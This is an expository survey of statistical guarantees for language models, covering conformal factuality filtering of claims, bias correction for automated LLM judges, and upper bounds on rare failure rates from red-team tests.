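*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended split conformal prediction to errors that come in degrees. In one example, a model gives each pixel in an image of the gut a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the software marks every pixel whose probability is above a cutoff. The loss for an image is the share of the polyp's pixels left unmarked. A lower cutoff misses less of the polyp but marks more healthy tissue.

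Conformal risk control chooses the least strict setting $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ calibration images and $B$ is the largest possible loss, here 1. With 99 images and a target of 10%, the average calibration loss can be at most 9.1%. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 10%. With 1,000 calibration images, the loss on test images averaged 9.9%.

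To see why this works, suppose the new image's loss were known at every setting. One could then average the loss over all $n+1$ images and choose the least strict setting where the average is at most $\alpha$. Under exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss would also be at most $\alpha$. In practice its loss is unknown, so the rule uses the largest possible value, $B$. The resulting setting is at least as strict, so the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$ as long as the loss never rises when the setting gets stricter.

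If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule is the same as split conformal prediction. The guarantee still applies only to the average loss, so a loss of 10% could mean that the software misses a tenth of every polyp or that it misses one polyp in ten entirely.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried the method on questions people had typed into Google. For each question, the system returned a list of candidate answers, and the loss measured how little the best candidate overlapped with a reference answer. The average loss matched the 30% target almost exactly. But a list of candidates is of little use for requests that call for longer text, such as a biography.

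### When a stricter setting does more harm

Some natural losses can rise as the setting gets stricter. Suppose an answer contains four claims, one of them false, and the loss is the share of claims that are false. If a stricter filter removes a true claim, the loss rises from 25% to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for losses like this, conformal risk control can give an expected loss close to the maximum, whatever the target.

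They offer a repair that replaces the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one. The new loss can't rise as the setting gets stricter, so the guarantee holds again, but the chosen setting may be far too cautious if the original loss often rose. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss instead of to each case. Correcting the average is less cautious, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of calibration data grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, which roughly means that leaving out one case doesn't make the chosen setting much worse for that case. A loss that never rises ensures stability, but other losses may too.

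*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) had already avoided the condition by treating the choice of setting as a series of statistical tests. Each test starts from the hypothesis that a setting's expected loss exceeds $\alpha$. The calibration data give a p-value, which bounds the probability of an average loss as low as the one observed if the hypothesis were true. A small p-value is evidence that the setting is safe. Testing many settings makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance, so the method corrects for the number of tests. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, every setting it accepts has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$, so the user can pick whichever is most useful.

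This guarantee is stronger than one that holds on average over calibration sets, so a setting must leave fewer flawed answers to pass. Suppose a developer has 100 independent calibration answers and wants at most 10% of filtered answers to contain a false claim. Conformal risk control can accept a setting that left 9 flawed answers, because $(9+1)/101$ is just under 10%. If the developer wants 90% confidence that the chosen setting meets the target and has 20 settings to test, the simplest correction divides the allowed 10% chance of error equally among the tests. A setting then passes only if it left at most 2 flawed answers. The developer can instead test the settings in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure. This procedure needs no further correction, so a setting can pass with up to 5 flawed answers.

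### Removing the doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) treats an ordinary written answer as a prediction set. The method relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" but not "Lincoln was born in Idaho".

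Each answer therefore corresponds to the set of all more specific statements that entail it. For "born in Kentucky", the set contains every possible birthplace in Kentucky. The answer is correct exactly when its set contains the truth, so a guarantee of coverage is also a guarantee of correctness. Making an answer vaguer enlarges its set, until an answer with no content includes every possibility. Listing the set is unnecessary because the answer itself represents it.

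In practice, Mohri and Hashimoto make answers vaguer by deleting claims:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into small, separate claims.
2. To score the claims, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question. A claim gains a point for each answer that supports it and loses one for each that contradicts it. GPT-4's stated confidence breaks ties.
3. For each calibration question, a person checks every claim. The question's score is the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims, which lies just above the highest-scoring false one.
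4. These scores set the threshold for new answers, as in split conformal prediction. With 25 questions and an 80% target, it is the 21st lowest score.
5. For a new question, the method removes every claim below the threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into prose.

By the usual ranking argument, the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from a new answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof covers the list of claims, and extends to the final prose only if GPT-4 neither adds nor drops anything when it merges the claims.

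One test question asked for a biography of Michael Valpy. GPT-4's answer described him as a Canadian journalist, author and lecturer, born in Toronto on 30 July 1942 and best known as a senior writer for *The Globe and Mail*. It also mentioned his news reporting, several books on Canadian politics and history, teaching posts at several universities and three nominations for the Governor General's Award. With an 80% target, the filter removed the date and place of birth and the award nominations, and kept the rest. Counting supporting answers suits such details because an invented birthday tends to change from one sample to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai did.

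Removing claims raised the share of GPT-4's answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a set of requests for biographies. The share rose from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions, the Google queries, and from 75% to 95% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The biographies lost about half of their claims, and the answers to Google queries lost about a quarter. On MATH, removing about a tenth of the claims was enough for a gain of 15 points.

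These figures come from just 50 questions per dataset. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split the questions into halves for calibration and testing, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

The filter also depends on false claims getting low scores. If all five extra answers repeated a false claim for more than a fifth of the calibration questions, an 80% filter based on the count alone would delete every claim from every answer. The guarantee would still hold, since an empty answer contains nothing false.

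### A different level for each question

The guarantee averages over questions, so the filter can work well for famous people and badly for obscure ones. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered biographies were less often correct when the subject was likely to be rare in the training data. They also objected that the filter removes too much, keeping only 24% of claims on average for medical questions with a 90% target.

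They made two changes, both based on their earlier method, which lets the threshold vary with a case's features. The first improves the claim scores. They combine four scores instead of using one, and train the weights so that the filter keeps as many claims as possible. This raised the share of claims kept to 39%.

The second change lowers the guarantee level for hard questions. GPT-3.5 gave a four-sentence answer when asked how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required deleting nearly all of that answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The method sets a level for each question that is meant to keep at least 70% of the claims, and it reports that level to the user. The levels ranged from 50% to 85% in the medical tests.

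A level that changes from question to question is useful only if it is calibrated, so here the coverage guarantee becomes a calibration guarantee again. Cherian and colleagues prove such a guarantee within groups, such as medical topics. For example, among answers on one topic with a stated level between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claims. This closely resembles multicalibration, but it holds on average over draws of the calibration set.

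The user gets a longer answer and an honest warning. But at 63%, more than a third of such answers may contain a false claim, and a patient can't tell from the number which claim to doubt.

### Empty answers and unfamiliar claims

Many systems now look up documents before they answer, which might make filtering easier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this on biographies, mathematics problems and Google queries. They gave each model a reference text with enough information to answer the question, so an empty answer was always a failure. They used 13 open models with 135 million to 117 billion parameters, and smaller models trained only to judge whether a text supports a claim.

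At high target levels, the filter often removed every claim. The standard measure of factuality counts an empty answer as correct, so it does not show how often this happens. If 60% of answers were empty and a quarter of the rest contained a false claim, the measured factuality would still be 90%. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers keep at least one claim, and how often those answers are correct.

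Using larger models to score the claims didn't reliably help. On biographies, a small model that compared each claim with the whole reference text matched or beat much larger language models and used far less computing. On mathematics, the larger language models kept more of the true claims than the small model did.

Chen and colleagues then broke exchangeability in two ways. First, they set the threshold with Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims and applied it to answers from other models. Factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. Some of the smaller scoring models seemed robust to the shift, but they achieved this by deleting many more true claims, and the robustness disappeared when the researchers switched to another language model.

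Second, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in test answers with plausible falsehoods. A language model wrote the falsehoods and kept only those it judged it might have produced itself. Factuality fell sharply as the share of falsehoods grew. Putting the same share of falsehoods into the calibration answers brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty. Better calibration can't fix this, because the scores didn't separate the falsehoods from the true claims.

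### The same model at another temperature

The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only how the model runs. They tested 12 settings, combining four temperatures with three levels of numerical precision (16, 8 and 4 bits per number). Companies often lower the precision to save memory. The study covered eight small models and four sets of multiple-choice or classification questions, using ordinary prediction sets with a 90% target.

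The table gives average coverage across the eight models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The last two columns describe the 11 cases in which calibration used a different setting.

| Questions | Same setting | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia (sorting text by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

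On a fourth set, about commands for phones, the average effect was only a few points.

In the example of "cat", "dog" and "fox", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability of "dog" from 11% to about 2%. A set of all answers above 10% then excludes "dog", so if the animal is a dog, the set does not contain the correct answer.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either temperature or precision is enough to cause a failure. The arithmetic supports this for temperature, but their evidence on precision alone is weaker because the averages in both experiments on this question include calibration settings where temperature and precision both differ.

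A developer who can't predict the setting can calibrate separately for each one and use the most cautious threshold. This gives a worst-case guarantee over the listed settings. It restored the target in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. The study didn't test claim filters, but a filter that counts agreement between sampled answers also depends on the temperature, because a higher temperature makes the samples vary more.

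### Choosing better answers instead of deleting claims

Deleting claims is especially harmful when they depend on one another. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's mathematics examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of $i$ and got the middle one wrong. The filter correctly removed that step, but this left the user with a sum that had one term unevaluated.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects whole answers without editing them. The system samples 20 answers to each question. A second model estimates the probability that each claim in an answer is right, assuming the earlier ones are, and the product of these estimates is the answer's score. The system discards answers that score below a threshold, then either picks one of the rest at random or abstains. Before any answers are discarded, abstaining has a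 weight of 10% and each answer has 4.5%. If five answers pass, the chance of abstaining is $10/32.5$, or 31%. If none pass, the system always abstains.

Conformal risk control sets the threshold, but the loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If one of the five surviving answers is false, the chance of choosing it is $4.5/32.5$, or 14%. If a stricter threshold removes two of the true answers, that chance rises to $4.5/23.5$, or 19%. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore use the 2022 repair, replacing each loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. In their tests, this made the method only slightly more cautious.

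The new method was compared with claim filtering on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Both methods met their targets. On mathematics, filtering left many solutions incomplete once the target reached about 60%. The new method gave complete solutions more often at high targets, even with abstentions counted as incomplete.

The results on biographies were less favourable. At high targets, GPT-5.4 rated the answers that the new method gave as more useful than filtered answers. But when the ratings included abstentions, filtering scored higher, because GPT-5.4 rated a shortened biography above none. The answers that the new method gave were also slightly less likely to be entirely true. Abstentions count as correct, so they can offset false claims in the answers that users see. Sampling can't produce a good biography of someone the model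 knows little about.

### Who decides what is factual

In these guarantees, a claim is "factual" if the person or model labelling the calibration claims judges it to be. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this, and say their proof holds whether the labels come from experts, crowd workers or an automated fact-checker. They labelled the claims themselves using Google, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect.

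By 2026, researchers were using language models for most of this work. Emmenegger and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and, for biographies, gave it the subject's Wikipedia article. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano and compared its judgments with those of two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues take this as support for using the model, since it did about as well as a person.

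The same figures show that the labels are uncertain. The students disagreed on more than a quarter of the claims, whereas a 90% guarantee allows only one answer in ten to contain any false claim, so replacing one student with the other could move the threshold considerably. The guarantee also does not correct for the judge's mistakes. If a tenth of the answers the judge approves contain a falsehood it missed, a filter that exactly meets a 90% target may leave only 81% of answers free of false claims.

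## Trustworthy evaluation scores from imperfect automated judges, 2023 to 2026

Developers now often use one language model to grade another's answers, so a judge that overlooks false claims also distorts benchmark scores. But even a perfect judge's score is uncertain, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have included.

### How precise a benchmark score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. The score then estimates the model's average over that whole supply. If a model gets a share $\bar s$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

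$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}}.$$

A score of 80% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 84%. Across many such benchmarks, about 95% of the intervals should contain the model's true accuracy. Statisticians call this share coverage too.

Many benchmarks have questions that come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller's correction adds a term for each pair of questions in the same cluster:

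$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)},$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$. The products are mostly positive if a model tends to do well or badly on a whole cluster. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. For one Anthropic model, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions were worth only about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test, it tripled the standard error.

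Comparing two models takes many questions, even when both models answer the same ones and the analyst uses the difference in their scores on each question. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 970 questions to detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time. This assumes scores with no randomness from sampling answers, such as the probability a model gives to the right choice. With one sampled answer per question and the same spread of difficulty, the benchmark needs four times as many questions, about 3,900.

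These formulas rely on a normal approximation, which is poor for small benchmarks. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of different sizes and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Miller's clustered intervals also contained it less often than they should on small benchmarks.

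For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely. After 20 right answers out of 20, both put the lower limit at about 84%. The main simulations gave the Bayesian interval an advantage because they also drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of true accuracies, the Bayesian interval still generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

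### What an imperfect judge does to a score

The methods above don't help if the grades are wrong. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used automated judges because human ratings are costly and older measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, work badly on open-ended questions. An automated judge either grades a single answer or picks the better of two.

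Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity). If a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge passes a share

$$p = 0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta) = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta.$$

A model that is always wrong scores 30%, and one that is always right scores 90%. The score is too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above it. A 10-point gap in true accuracy between two models becomes a 6-point gap in their scores.

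Grading more answers doesn't remove the judge's bias. If the true accuracy is 50%, the expected score is 60%. With 100 graded answers, the 95% interval is roughly 50% to 70% and contains the true accuracy a little under half the time. With 10,000, the interval is roughly 59% to 61% and almost never contains it. The standard error measures only sampling variation, which shrinks as the sample grows, so the interval narrows around 60%.

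*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that an imperfect judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, of which 84 are right. Model A gets those 84 right and 6 more, for a total of 90, but it scores 94 because it disagrees with the judge only on those 6. Model B gets the same 84 right and 12 more, for a total of 96, but it scores 88 because the judge marks those 12 correct answers wrong.

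Researchers often justify using an automated judge by reporting how closely it agrees with people. According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge that agrees with the true grades 85% of the time can still score a model up to 15 percentage points too high or too low. That level of agreement alone guarantees that two models are ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

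In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a judge with little random error but a slight preference for one system, perhaps because that system's answers are longer, makes a small false difference look statistically significant.

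### Working backwards from the judge's error rates

If the judge's error rates are known, the equation for $p$ can be solved for the true accuracy:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If it passes 80% of all answers, the corrected accuracy is $(0.8+0.7-1)/(0.9+0.7-1) = 0.5/0.6$, or about 83%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first posted in November 2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval.

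The error rates must be estimated from answers that both the judge and a person have graded, so they are uncertain too. The division magnifies every error. Dividing by 0.6 makes errors two-thirds larger, and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 60% would make them five times as large.

Human labels alone can give a better estimate than the judge's corrected score. Lee and colleagues compare the two for a fixed number of human labels, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited answers. A judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must get more than about 85% of each kind right before its corrected score can beat the human labels alone. At 90%, the judge helps only if the evaluated model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, was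 good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction that doesn't need separate error rates. It was meant for scientists with a few careful measurements and many machine-learning predictions, for example of protein structures. Applied to a judge, it takes the average grade on many answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the few that people have labelled:

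$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the judge's grade (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), $\tilde X_i$ is one of the $N$ unlabelled answers, and $Y_i$ is the human label for $X_i$, one of the $n$ labelled ones. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On 200 others, it passes 160 while people accept 167. The judge's average error is −3.5 points, so the estimate is 83.5%. The 95% interval is

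$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the judge's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its grades.

With human labels alone, the quantity under the root would be $\sigma^2_Y/n$. When $N$ is large, the judge therefore helps only if its errors vary less than the labels do, which is hard to achieve when the model being evaluated is strong. If a model answers correctly 95% of the time, marking every answer correct would be wrong for only 5% of answers, while the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity is wrong for 11%. Using that judge would make the interval almost 50% wider than using the human labels alone.

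Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight $\lambda$ that the method estimates from the data:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \text{human average} + \lambda\,\bigl(\text{judge's average on unlabelled answers} - \text{judge's average on labelled ones}\bigr).$$

The weight $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, while $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels. With the best weight, the interval is no wider than the one from human labels alone, apart from error in estimating that weight.

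Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive variance formulas for all these methods. For the judge in the example, a true accuracy of 83.3%, 10,000 judged answers and 200 random human labels, the formulas give these results:

| Method | Centre of the interval, on average | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | ±0.8 |
| Human labels alone | 83% | ±5.2 |
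| Error-rate correction | 83% | ±7.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 83% | ±5.1 |
| The same with the best weight (about 0.5) | 83% | ±4.3 |

The interval from the judge's grades alone is by far the narrowest, but it is the only one that misses the true score. Adding the judge's grades for 10,000 answers narrows the interval from human grades by less than a point on each side.

### How many labels a judge can save

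The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's grades and the true ones. With unlimited judged answers and the best weight, each human label is worth as much as

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.31, so 200 labels do the work of about 290. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, which makes each label worth up to 1.7, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

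Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can save more than half of the human labels otherwise needed, however many answers the judge grades.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and also rejects ten right ones. Half of its 20 rejections are then mistakes, and each label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. The factor is lower if some of the judge's ten mistakes are wrong answers that it accepts.

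The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw a factor above 2, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

### How often uncorrected intervals miss

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity at 21 levels of true accuracy, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. Uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every level.

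Chen and colleagues tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They took three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model, with 414 to 494 votes each, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict the votes. They gave the methods the human votes for only a random tenth of the cases and repeated this 1,000 times, with a target of 90% coverage.

The uncorrected intervals had 0% coverage in three of the six combinations of judge and match-up. In another, they had nearly perfect coverage because the judge's errors happened to cancel. Error-rate correction reached 100% coverage, but its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless for estimating a win rate. Prediction-powered inference gave widths of 35 to 44 points, and tuning the weight reduced them to 27 to 30, with coverage close to the target.

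Even the narrowest of these intervals are not evidence that the judges were useful. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide by the ordinary formula. Both judges were only modestly better than chance at predicting which answer people would prefer, so their grades contained little information for any correction to recover.

### What the labelled answers must have in common with the rest

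Chen and colleagues prefer the tuned method for its narrower intervals, while Lee and colleagues prefer error-rate correction because it tolerates one kind of distribution shift. For example, the 200 labelled answers might come from an older model that was right half the time. If the judge passes 60% of them, it overstates that model's accuracy by 10 points on average. If it then passes 80% of the new model's answers, prediction-powered inference subtracts those 10 points and estimates an accuracy of 70%, although the true figure is 83%. Error-rate correction still gives 83% because it uses the judge's separate pass rates for right and wrong answers.

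| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge's two kinds of error cancel |
| Human labels alone | The labelled answers are right as often as the rest |
| Prediction-powered inference | The judge's average error is the same on labelled and unlabelled answers |
| The same with a tuned weight | The labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation |
| Error-rate correction | The judge accepts the same share of right answers, and the same share of wrong ones, in both sets |

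A random sample of the new model's own answers satisfies every assumption except the first. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must not depend on the labelled data. A developer who adjusts the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 200 labels therefore can't reuse those labels to measure the judge's error, just as a hospital can't use its calibration patients to choose its model.

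### One correction for two models

Error-rate correction tolerates a change in accuracy, but error rates measured on one model may not apply to another, because the judge may miss more of one model's mistakes. Suppose models A and B are both right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from either model. It rejects 70% of A's wrong answers but only 50% of B's, which are more persuasive, so it passes 72% of A's answers and 78% of B's. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A gives 70% for A and 80% for B, which widens the gap between two equally accurate models from 6 points to 10.

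Fiedler found this on real exam questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (May 2026). The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge alone | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Shared error-rate correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
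| Separate error-rate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered, tuned weight | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a very large and apparently certain deficit. The judge was barely better than chance at grading Gemma's answers and considerably better at grading Qwen's. The tuned method, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. That method is unbiased when the labels are chosen at random, however bad the judge is, so an unlucky set of labels may explain the overstatement.

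Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model, and the difference between the models, before trusting a shared correction. A large difference is a clear reason not to trust it, but a small difference is only weak evidence that it is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The check also requires labels for both models, which cancels much of the labeling effort saved by sharing a correction.

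### Too few labels, and wrong ones

Error-rate correction can fail if people have labelled too few examples of one class. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether films and products that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Arawjo's software does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

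All these methods also treat the human labels as the truth. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, if the labels contain mistakes, the judge's measured error rates describe how often it disagrees with the annotator. Suppose the annotator accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. A flawless correction would converge on 81% for a model whose true accuracy is 83%. If the annotator's own error rates are known, and the judge and the annotator make their mistakes independently, a further correction can recover the true figure. Measuring those rates requires a more reliable source of labels, which can be hard to find, as the graduate students' disagreement on 27% of biographical claims shows.

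## Bounding rare failures before deployment, 2024 to 2026

### A test with no failures

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test prompts and none of the answers is harmful. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as it did for the model that got all 20 questions right, but the true failure rate may be higher than zero. If the model fails with probability $q$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit $U$ is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

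$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses but would pass this test one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials.

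*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same limit for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text and warns against overinterpreting it. As with prediction sets, the 95% describes the procedure, not any one result. The tester must also fix the number of trials in advance. If a developer reruns the test with fresh prompts until a run has no failures, a model with a failure rate of 0.3% has a 64% chance of passing within 20 runs.

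The trials must also be independent. Related prompts, like clustered benchmark questions, provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 1,000 prompts are ten requests with 100 rewordings each, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike, there are only ten independent trials and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%.

### How much a clean test should change a belief

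Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave before others do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how strongly a clean red-team test favours one failure rate over another that is twice as high. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public benchmark, the result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 14. The factor is only 1.3 for 0.05% over 0.1%, and 1.03 for 0.005% over 0.01%, which is almost no evidence.

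More prompts make a test more informative. But if a developer can run at most 100,000, a test with no failures cuts the odds of the higher rate by less than half when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Kaur also finds that a clean test is stronger evidence than a test with one failure when the question is whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A single failure in 520 trials also favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times and one with a 0.5% rate about 2.6 times. However, a single failure still proves that the model can produce the harmful output, and no number of clean trials can disprove that.

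### Two bounds and a proposal for regulators

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, extends the zero-failure calculation to tests with some failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which a test would have only a 5% chance of showing as few failures as it did. In 1,000 trials, one failure instead of none raises the limit from 0.3% to 0.47%.

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, applies to any score between 0 and 1. The probability that the true average exceeds the observed one by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With no failures, this gives a 95% upper limit of

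$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}},$$

which is 3.9% after 1,000 trials, or 13 times the Clopper–Pearson limit. The inequality has to allow for outcomes as variable as coin tosses, and rare failures vary much less. The difference grows as the target gets stricter:

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed, Clopper–Pearson | Clean trials needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
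| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a system of AI regulation that relies on Hoeffding's inequality. Levy and Perl criticize laws such as the EU AI Act for requiring high-risk systems to be safe without setting an acceptable failure rate. They want a public authority to set that rate, and the range of conditions it applies to, before anyone tests the system. They compare this choice to setting a speed limit, which also accepts some accidents in exchange for other benefits. The developer would then have to show that the system's failure rate is below the acceptable rate.

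One example is a car's emergency braking system, with a threshold of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour borrowed from aviation. The developer would sample images of pedestrians, distort each one at random many times, and record the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer. The developer would then fit a normal distribution to these confidences to get the probability of an error for each image, average over the images, and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality to get the upper limit.

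Levy and Perl say the developer can calculate the number of images in advance but don't give the result. At 99% confidence it is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$, which would take 73 years to process at a billion images a second. Clopper–Pearson would need 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Levy and Perl admit that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and could make developers abandon models that are safe enough, but with this threshold no model could pass.

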